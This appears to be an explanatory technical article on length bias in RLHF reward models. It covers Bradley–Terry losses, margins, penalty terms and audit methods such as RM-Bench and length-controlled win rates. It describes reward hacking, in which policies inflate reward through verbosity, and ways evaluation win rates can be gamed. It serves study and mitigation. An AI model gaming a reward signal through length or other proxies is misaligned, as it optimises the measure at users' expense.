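# Margins and regularisation terms in reward models, and whether they separate length from quality

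## How reward models learn from preference pairs, and why length gets in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which ought to rise with the answer's quality. Often it also rises with the answer's length, and language models trained against such a score become wordy. Developers have tried to prevent this by changing the reward model's loss, the quantity that training minimises. Some subtract a number, called a margin, from the difference between the two answers' scores, and others add a penalty term to the loss. Whether either change separates length from quality depends partly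 on which properties of the scores the ordinary loss already determines.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The choice may come from a person, another language model or votes on a website. For the dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair on a six-step scale, with three grades for each answer, from "slightly better" to "much better". According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most developers discard such grades and keep only which answer was preferred. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score.

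The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison, converts two scores into a probability. Write Δr for the chosen score minus the rejected score. The probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(Δr), where σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

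loss = −log σ(Δr)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.313. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.693. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.313. With a gap of 3 in the right direction, it would be 0.049. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs the model gets wrong and hardly at all on pairs it already separates widely. But the loss never reaches zero, so any feature that widens the gap on most pairs still lowers it a little.

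This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss, 0.313, as scores of 2 and 1, and the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by some f(x) that depends on the prompt x alone, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. If a reward model raises the scores of all answers to an essay prompt by the same amount, this does no harm because the increase cancels in the subtraction. But a bonus for each token does not cancel when the two answers differ in length, as they usually do.

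### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers train or select for high reward. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, and adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change which answer is kept.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The usual objective is the average reward minus a charge for drifting away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

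maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The KL for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 at N = 16. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling cancels any term f(x) that depends only on the prompt, so adding one to the reward changes neither the best policy nor the loss.

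A small length bonus in the reward model can produce a strong preference for length in the policy trained on it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 per token regardless of quality, and one of two equally good answers is 100 tokens longer. The longer answer scores 0.2 higher, which gives it a preference probability of 0.55, a bias that few accuracy tests would detect. With a KL coefficient β of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55. Actual training stops well short of this optimum but moves towards it.

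The scale of the scores matters too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. Any term in the reward model's loss that stretches the scores therefore also changes how strongly training optimises the policy for reward, unless the developer retunes β.

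Most training of a policy against a reward model uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers, compares each reward with the value predicted by a second learned model, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the second model. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels any shift in reward that depends only on the prompt, and the division cancels the reward's overall scale, but a longer answer that earns a bonus for its length still gains an advantage over the others in its group.

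Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward as β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss because both answers share a prompt. The remaining term, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is the implicit reward, and DPO minimises −log σ of the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The data and the loss are the same as in reward-model training, so a bias towards long answers in the pairs can also reach the policy through DPO.

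Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the reward was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and then optimised against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. In their reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to settings. More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits a policy's best true gain as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, across models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, the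 square-root term rises by only about 40 per cent.

Length is the familiar case. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, describe verbosity as the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice.

### How a slight preference for length becomes a large one

In preference data, the chosen answers tend to be only slightly longer than the rejected ones. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen answers in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones in its preference data. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that annotators leaned towards the longer answer when the difference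 in length was moderate, but towards the shorter one when it was very large.

The preference for longer answers is partly justified. Thorough answers with supporting evidence tend to be longer, and users sometimes explicitly ask for detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges in discussing its limitations. A correlation between reward and length is therefore not a fault in itself. Length bias here means a difference in reward caused by length alone, with answer quality held fixed.

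*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed how far a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference for longer answers in its training data. The team trained reward models and PPO policies from Llama-7B, a small open model, on three preference datasets. WebGPT holds about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack holds 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD holds 40,000 synthetic dialogue pairs, in which instructions in the prompt made one answer better or worse.

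| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

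The correlations are calculated within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so reward shifts that depend only on the prompt cannot produce them. To measure how much of the reward gain from PPO was independent of length, the researchers grouped answers into length buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain was independent of length. The share was larger on Stack, partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

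In the last row, PPO optimised a formula that peaked at a target length instead of a learned reward, yet the policy did about as well as the ordinary one. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour longer answers, but they evidently didn't judge on length alone. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, leaving more descriptive writing as the way to reach the target. If so, optimising for length improved some answers, which makes length and quality harder to separate.

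They also studied how the reward models came to depend on length by tracking the score gap on each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, which means the models had trouble learning from most pairs. When a model was confident, it tended to prefer the longer answer, even when that was the wrong choice. Length is easy to detect, and the longer answer is the preferred one slightly more often than not, so relying on length lowers the loss. Balancing the length differences in the data did not reliably fix the problem. On WebGPT it took the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13 but cut accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely above guessing, and on RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. Tripling the KL coefficient shortened WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but they lost to ordinary PPO's answers in 55 per cent of comparisons.

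One exception is a reward model trained on harmlessness judgements, whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because short refusals are often harmless. Whether the shortcut favours longer or shorter responses depends on what the annotators were judging.

Policies then produce answers longer than those in the data. Park and colleagues trained DPO models on the dialogue and summary sets above, where chosen answers were only three or four tokens longer on average than rejected ones. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, many of them outside the range of lengths that annotators had compared. Lower values of β gave longer answers. No preference pair constrains the reward at such lengths, so the model extrapolates whatever relation between length and reward it has learned.

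In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark, and found a length-related bias in every one. An older model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated against verbosity, penalised them so heavily that they preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Overcorrection of this kind removes so much reward for length that good long answers score too low. An auditor therefore cannot assume in advance whether a reward model is biased towards long answers or short ones.

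### Inside the sigmoid or outside it

A correction to the loss can sit in one of two places. A margin m goes inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(Δr − m)

With a margin of 1, a pair whose scores differ by 1 has a loss of 0.693, the same as a pair with equal scores and no margin, so training keeps widening the gap. With a negative margin, training pushes the scores apart less. Three kinds of margin are in use, and only the length margin is meant to address length.

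| Kind | Value of m | Effect on the score gap | Aimed at length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-strength margin | Larger the better the chosen answer was judged to be | Wider for clear preferences | No |
| Length margin | −α(chosen length − rejected length) | Narrower if the chosen answer is longer, wider if it is shorter | Yes |
| Target margin | The same constant for every pair | Wider for every pair | No |

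Meta's Llama 2 used a preference-strength margin, which Llama 3 dropped, as Lambert recounts. Park and colleagues added a length margin to DPO. With that margin, if α is 0.01 and the score gap is 1, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one makes m −0.5 and lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.201. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, m is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474. Preferences for shorter answers therefore change the scores more than preferences for longer ones. The other two kinds of margin can still alter a length bias by accident, because a model trained to widen its score gaps may use whichever feature makes that easiest.

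A penalty term goes outside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(Δr) + λP

P is a quantity the developer wants to keep small, and λ is its weight. In *ODIN*, P includes the size of the correlation between the quality score and the number of tokens, computed over a whole batch of answers. A margin applies to one pair at a time, and its effect fades once the model scores the two answers far apart. A penalty can depend on many answers at once, and it continues to affect training however well the model already ranks them. Because a penalty on length correlation treats padding and useful detail alike, a heavy weight risks overcorrection.

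A reward model can shift the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount without changing any preference between them or the optimal policy. When a batch mixes prompts, the model can therefore lower the overall correlation between score and length by giving lower scores to every answer on prompts that attract long answers, without reducing its bonus for length within each prompt.

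## Measuring how much a reward model depends on length

Before changing the loss, a developer needs to know whether the reward model depends on length, how strongly, and in which direction. The easiest checks use the training pairs or a batch of scored answers. They can show that reward and length rise together, but finding out why requires answers written for that purpose.

### How often the longer answer wins

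The first check, which needs no reward model, is to measure the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer has more tokens. Leaving ties aside, that share is also the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer. On the WebGPT comparisons, the rule is right 55.7 per cent of the time. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on them reached 61.5 per cent, only about six percentage points better.

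Average lengths are a poor substitute for this count. If the shorter answer wins nine pairs out of ten by 10 tokens each, and the longer answer wins the tenth by 200, the chosen answers are 11 tokens longer on average. It is also useful to break the share down by the size of the difference in length. In data like those of *Cheems*, whose annotators' preference reversed at very large differences, an overall share of 50 per cent could hide two opposite preferences.

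Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared lengths in 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones. This comparison doesn't measure how much a reward model depends on length, because the model can exaggerate a slight imbalance in the data. The comparison also doesn't show whether the longer answers deserved to be chosen.

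### Correlation across prompts and within them

The next check scores a set of answers and correlates reward with length. A pooled correlation puts the answers to all prompts into one calculation. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt, and the two can disagree completely. Take two prompts, two answers to each, and two imaginary reward models:

| | Tokens | Reward, model 1 | Reward, model 2 |
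|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter answer | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt A, longer answer | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt B, shorter answer | 400 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Prompt B, longer answer | 500 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Pooled correlation | | 0.98 | 0 |
| Extra reward for the longer answer to the same prompt | | 0 | 1 |

For model 1, the lengths average 262.5 and the rewards average 2. Multiplying each length's deviation from its average by the matching reward's deviation, and adding up the products, gives 750. Dividing by √(146,875 × 4), from the two sums of squared deviations, gives a pooled correlation of 0.98, even though the slope within each prompt is zero. The correlation arises because model 1 gives higher scores on prompt B, where the answers happen to be long, and a shift of that kind does no harm. Model 2 has a pooled correlation of exactly zero, but best-of-N would pick the longer answer for both prompts.

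The within-prompt correlation is therefore the relevant one for training a policy. Measuring it takes many answers per prompt, because two answers with different lengths and rewards always give a correlation of 1 or −1. Singhal and colleagues used eight, and Fein and colleagues used 64. Correlation also doesn't show how much the reward changes with length. A reward that rises by 0.001 per hundred tokens can correlate with length as closely as one that rises by 1. An auditor should also report the slope, in reward per token, and check how it varies across prompts, since positive and negative slopes can average to zero.

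Fein and colleagues show that a developer who checks only the pooled correlation between reward and length can wrongly conclude that a correction has nearly removed the length dependence. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, scored the answers with five reward models, and applied a published correction that estimates a single overall trend of reward with length and subtracts it. The mean absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the mean absolute correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the five models.

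Even a within-prompt correlation doesn't measure length bias, since the longer answers may be better. But if a weak model tends to ramble when it loses track of the task, its long answers will be worse, and a correlation near zero may hide a bonus for length that offsets the lower reward for quality.

### Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer or shorter

Labelled pairs allow a sharper check, which compares the model's accuracy on test pairs where the chosen answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is shorter. A model that rewarded only length would get 100 per cent on the first group and zero on the second.

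*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs on chat, reasoning and safety, by whether the chosen answer is the longer one. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, was right on 95.1 per cent of pairs with a longer chosen answer and on 77.9 per cent of the others. Overall accuracy combines the two figures, so it does not show the 17-point gap.

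The gap still doesn't prove bias, because the two groups contain different questions. For example, correct answers to harmful requests are often brief refusals, so the group with shorter chosen answers may contain more safety questions. Splitting within each subject removes some of this difference. A small gap can also hide bias. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward-model benchmarks often take the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. When quality differs that plainly, a moderate bonus for length seldom changes which answer scores higher, so the bias doesn't show until a policy produces answers of similar quality but different length.

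### Length can carry information

The three checks so far don't separate length bias from whatever longer answers do better, which Hu and colleagues try to do. They propose that an answer's quality, as a judge sees it, is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and is defined to be independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the instruction. They estimate it as a conditional entropy, and it grows with length.

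To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the same instructions in different ways, then judge the results against its ordinary answers. Pasting the ordinary answer three times over made it longer without adding information, and it won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily. Asking for detail raised the win rate to 65.8 per cent, while asking for concision cut it to 16.0. Human evaluators showed the same pattern, preferring the detailed answers in 61.6 per cent of comparisons and the concise ones in 10.8. Beyond some length the win rate fell, from 71.2 per cent for answers averaging 708 words to 67.0 for those averaging 913.

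The experiments make a good case that judges reward added content rather than token count alone. The decomposition is weaker because it is an assumption, and it is hard to refute because desirability has to cover whatever entropy misses, including relevance. Hu and colleagues also attribute the decline at the greatest lengths to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency, so in practice desirability does depend on length.

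All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest on average, its ordinary answers next and its concise answers lowest. People ranked the three kinds in the same order, so this ranking alone gives an auditor no evidence of bias.

### Changing length while holding correctness fixed

School mathematics problems can help separate length from quality, because a correct solution can be short or long. Fein and colleagues built triplets of answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, checked the results, and kept one correct answer and one incorrect one. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. For the third answer, the same model rewrote the correct one to be at least two to three times longer while keeping its result. These longer answers averaged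 477 words.

For each question, each reward model then compared the incorrect answer with the concise correct answer and with the verbose correct answer. A model without length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The last column gives the pooled rank correlation between reward and length for the same models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer | Prefers verbose correct answer | Change in points | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 |
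|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |

DeBERTa, released in 2023, could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they were of similar length. Its score of 83.7 per cent on verbose answers therefore reflects a preference for length rather than skill at arithmetic. The four newer models overcorrect for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong answer on 18.8 per cent of questions when the right one was concise, and on 43.8 per cent when it was verbose. All five models had a positive pooled correlation between length and reward, so anyone relying on that figure would have added a length penalty to four models that already penalised length on these questions.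 Fein and colleagues narrowed the gaps by removing a length-related direction from the models' internal states.

Fein and colleagues report no second check that the verbose rewrites stayed correct, and an error introduced in rewriting would justify a lower score. Readers may also reasonably prefer a 171-word solution to a school problem over a 477-word one. The researchers' standard allows for this preference, as long as verbosity does not make a wrong answer beat a right one. The triplets also include no comparison between a verbose wrong answer and a concise right one.

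RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, uses 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct or appropriate answer (the "chosen" one) and a faulty answer (the "rejected" one). Both answers come in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every version of the chosen answer with every version of the rejected one gives a three-by-three grid of accuracies. "Normal" accuracy is the average of the three cells in which the styles match. "Easy" accuracy is the average of those in which the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy is the average of those in which the rejected answer does.

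In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct sentence.

The leading model in 2024 scored 89.0 per cent on easy comparisons and 46.6 on hard ones, where guessing gives 50. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which scored between 44.6 and 60.0 per cent on hard comparisons before any correction. The results of Shinoda and colleagues also allow a direct comparison between RM-Bench and the split of RewardBench by length:

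| Reward model | RewardBench, chosen longer | RewardBench, chosen shorter | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF (70 billion parameters) | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 52.4% |

The reward models GRM and INF look almost free of length bias on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench their accuracy falls by about 40 points when the faulty answer has the more elaborate style. The errors in RM-Bench are subtle, so style affects the result more.

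Some of that fall comes from Markdown, not length. To isolate length, an auditor should look at the two cells of the grid that compare concise answers with detailed plain ones, one where the concise answer is chosen and one where it is rejected. The auditor should also read the easy and hard figures together. When Shinoda and colleagues applied a regression-based length correction to FsfairX, its hard accuracy rose from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent, but its easy accuracy fell from 88.4 to 59.6 and the overall average stayed at 71.3. The correction had mostly replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

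JudgeBiasBench tests in one direction only. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took 500 human-labelled pairs from *HelpSteer3-Preference* for its length test. They had one Gemini model shorten the chosen answer and pad the rejected one, then had a stronger Gemini model judge the new pair, and kept the pair only if the verdict still matched the human label. That left 291. Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct judgements that become wrong after the rewriting:

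rate = (pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after) / (pairs judged correctly before)

Counting only the original pairs a model ranked correctly keeps ordinary mistakes out of the figure. Two models with nearly the same accuracy on the original pairs, 84.5 and 84.2 per cent, had length rates of 38.2 and 15.5 per cent, so accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to this weakness.

AllenAI-Llama-8B had the highest rate of the seven reward models tested, 38.2 per cent, yet it penalised verbosity more than any other on the mathematics triplets. It may score longer answers higher in general conversation and lower in worked solutions. Or, despite the filtering, the shortened answers may have lost content that deserved a higher score. Either way, a length bias measured on one kind of task doesn't carry over to another.

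A low rate is also ambiguous, because the better answer is always the shorter one after rewriting. A penalty on length therefore lowers the rate, and a heavily overcorrected model could get a rate near zero. The two lowest rates, 12.5 and 15.5 per cent, belong to Skywork models that penalised verbose correct answers in the GSM8K test. JudgeBiasBench needs a companion test in which the better answer is the longer one.

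Some evidence suggests that scores on such tests predict what happens in training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them by PPO and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench results and performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, against 0.21 for RewardBench. However, the sample was only four reward models, and the p-value was 0.07. Even a correction that gets perfect results on the audit data may fail on answers that a policy learns to produce later.

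### Removing length from a win rate

Developers usually evaluate the trained policy by having another language model compare its answers with a baseline's, but that judge can also be biased. In Zhou and colleagues' length test, general-purpose and specialised judge models reversed 11 to 74 per cent of their correct verdicts.

AlpacaEval, a common evaluation of this kind, has a version of GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what it would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, where m is the model, b the baseline, x the instruction and z an answer:

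P(m wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh[(len z_m − len z_b) / s] + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

The first difference, θ_m − θ_b, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The middle term is the effect of length. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of the length differences, puts them on a common scale, and tanh flattens out, so extra length beyond a certain point has little further effect. In the last term, γ_x is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, which the researchers estimate once across all models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model.

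To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average over instructions:

controlled win rate = 100 · E_x[σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)]

Suppose a model matches the baseline in every other respect, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent.

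The adjustment makes the evaluation harder to game. When the baseline model was asked to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent, but its controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The adjustment also raised the evaluation's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression can still attribute an effect of quality to length. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, φ absorbs that advantage and the adjustment removes it. If a model writes longer answers than the baseline on every instruction, there are no comparisons at equal length, and the controlled rate is an extrapolation. Dubois and colleagues also found that the controlled rate could be inflated by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the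 baseline's and about as long. The uncontrolled win rate was 3.7 per cent, but the controlled rate was 25.9 per cent because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Shrinking φ towards zero during fitting reduced the controlled rate to 12.2 per cent. Fein and colleagues add that one adjustment learned across all instructions may not hold within a single prompt, and best-of-N chooses among answers to a single prompt.

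Hu and colleagues go further and call the adjustment unreliable. Human evaluators gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 10.8 per cent, while the raw judge gave them 16.0 per cent and the controlled rate was 35.2 per cent. But the evaluators compared answers of unequal length, and the controlled rate estimates the win rate at equal length, so the two should differ somewhat. The dispute is over whether an answer deserves credit for the information its length allows.

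Their alternative is to match lengths before judging. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each model's answers with references from the same band. In these matched comparisons, the judge's win rates for GPT-4's answers were within about one point of human judges' win rates. They then tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO training that had lengthened its answers. DPO raised the 13-billion-parameter model's win rate by 6.5 points against the ordinary references and by 5.1 against the length-matched ones. Most of the gain also remained after length matching for the 7-billion and 70-billion models.

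## Margins set by how strongly one answer was preferred

Meta's annotators graded how strongly they preferred one answer over another, and Meta used these grades to set a margin in the reward-model loss for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open language models. Any effect of such a margin on length bias depends on how it changes the scores and on whether strongly preferred answers tend to be longer.

### The margin in Llama 2

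Meta's annotators picked the better of two answers and graded the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The developers gave each grade a number and subtracted it inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(Δr − m(grade))

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tested a small and a large set of margins on the helpfulness reward model, measuring how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly.

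| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin, m | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margin, m | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy, no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy, small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy, large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains were largest on clearly separated pairs, which Meta considered the most important for the final chat model. On the closest pairs, the large margin did slightly worse than no margin. Meta gave no error bars for these figures. It held out 1,000 test pairs from each of 14 weekly batches of annotations, so the sampling error on each average is at least 0.4 points. The comparison between the three models is somewhat more precise because they were tested on the same pairs, but half a point is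 still a small effect.

Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because it saw diminishing improvements from the term as the data grew. As the Llama 2 chat models improved, annotators had found more and more pairs nearly equal. The margin for those pairs is zero, which may be one reason the term helped less.

### Why the scores split into two clusters

Meta also plotted the reward scores on the test set. With a margin, the scores clustered towards the two extremes, and the large margin made this split more pronounced. Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of rewards.

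A worked case shows where the split comes from. Suppose 75 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. Without a margin, the average loss on this pair is −0.75 log σ(Δ) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ), where Δ is A's score minus B's. It is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.75, which gives Δ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The score gap then reproduces the annotators' split. Now apply a margin of 1 whichever answer the annotator picked:

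average loss = −0.75 log σ(Δ − 1) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ − 1)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.75 σ(1 − Δ) = 0.25 σ(1 + Δ), and the solution is Δ ≈ 1.78. Converted back into a probability, that gap implies that 86 per cent of annotators prefer A. The same calculation for other splits and a margin of 3 gives these best score gaps:

| Share preferring A | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
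| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

With a margin of 3, an evenly disputed pair keeps a reward gap of zero, but a 55 per cent majority is enough to move the gap a long way. This is because the loss on an evenly disputed pair is almost flat around zero. Widening the gap from 0 to 2 adds only 0.11 to the loss, compared with 0.43 without a margin. As a result, few pairs keep a gap near zero.

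The table assumes that the model can set every gap freely and that all annotators give the same grade. Llama 2's developers used the large margins only for pairs on which annotators mostly agree, so the real effect on close pairs is weaker than the table shows, but in the same direction.

Widening a gap between scores from 1.10 to 1.78 has the same effect on a policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by 1.6. A developer who compares policies trained with and without a margin at the same β may therefore mistake stronger optimisation for a change in which qualities the reward model scores highly. GRPO's rescaling does not undo a split of the scores into two clusters. Some developers instead use a penalty to limit the scale of the scores.

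### Multiplying the loss instead of subtracting a margin

At NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared Llama 2's margin with another way of using grades. Three to five annotators graded each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades, dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear favourite, and kept 6,766 pairs for training. Each had a strength m of 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better). The margin loss subtracted m inside the sigmoid, as in Llama 2, while the scaled loss multiplied the plain loss by it:

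scaled loss = −m log σ(Δr)

All the reward models started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, the plain loss scored 91.5, the margin loss 91.5 and the scaled loss 92.7. The researchers then repeated the comparison from a model they had already trained by regression to predict helpfulness ratings. The scores, in the same order, were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The regression model itself scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it.

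These are single scores on 2,985 test pairs, so a difference of one point is suggestive at best. The plain and margin losses tied overall but differed more on some types of question. When training started from the Llama model, adding the margin raised accuracy on safety questions from 90.5 to 94.6 per cent and lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8.

Both losses give more influence to strong preferences, but at different stages of training. The next table shows how hard each loss pushes apart the two scores in a pair with strength 3, measured by the size of the loss's derivative with respect to Δr.

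| Current score gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Loss multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

Multiplying the loss by 3 is equivalent to including the pair three times. This corrects mistakes on strong preferences quickly, then has little effect once the preferred answer scores well above the other. A margin keeps widening gaps that are already large, but it adds little on a badly misranked pair, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

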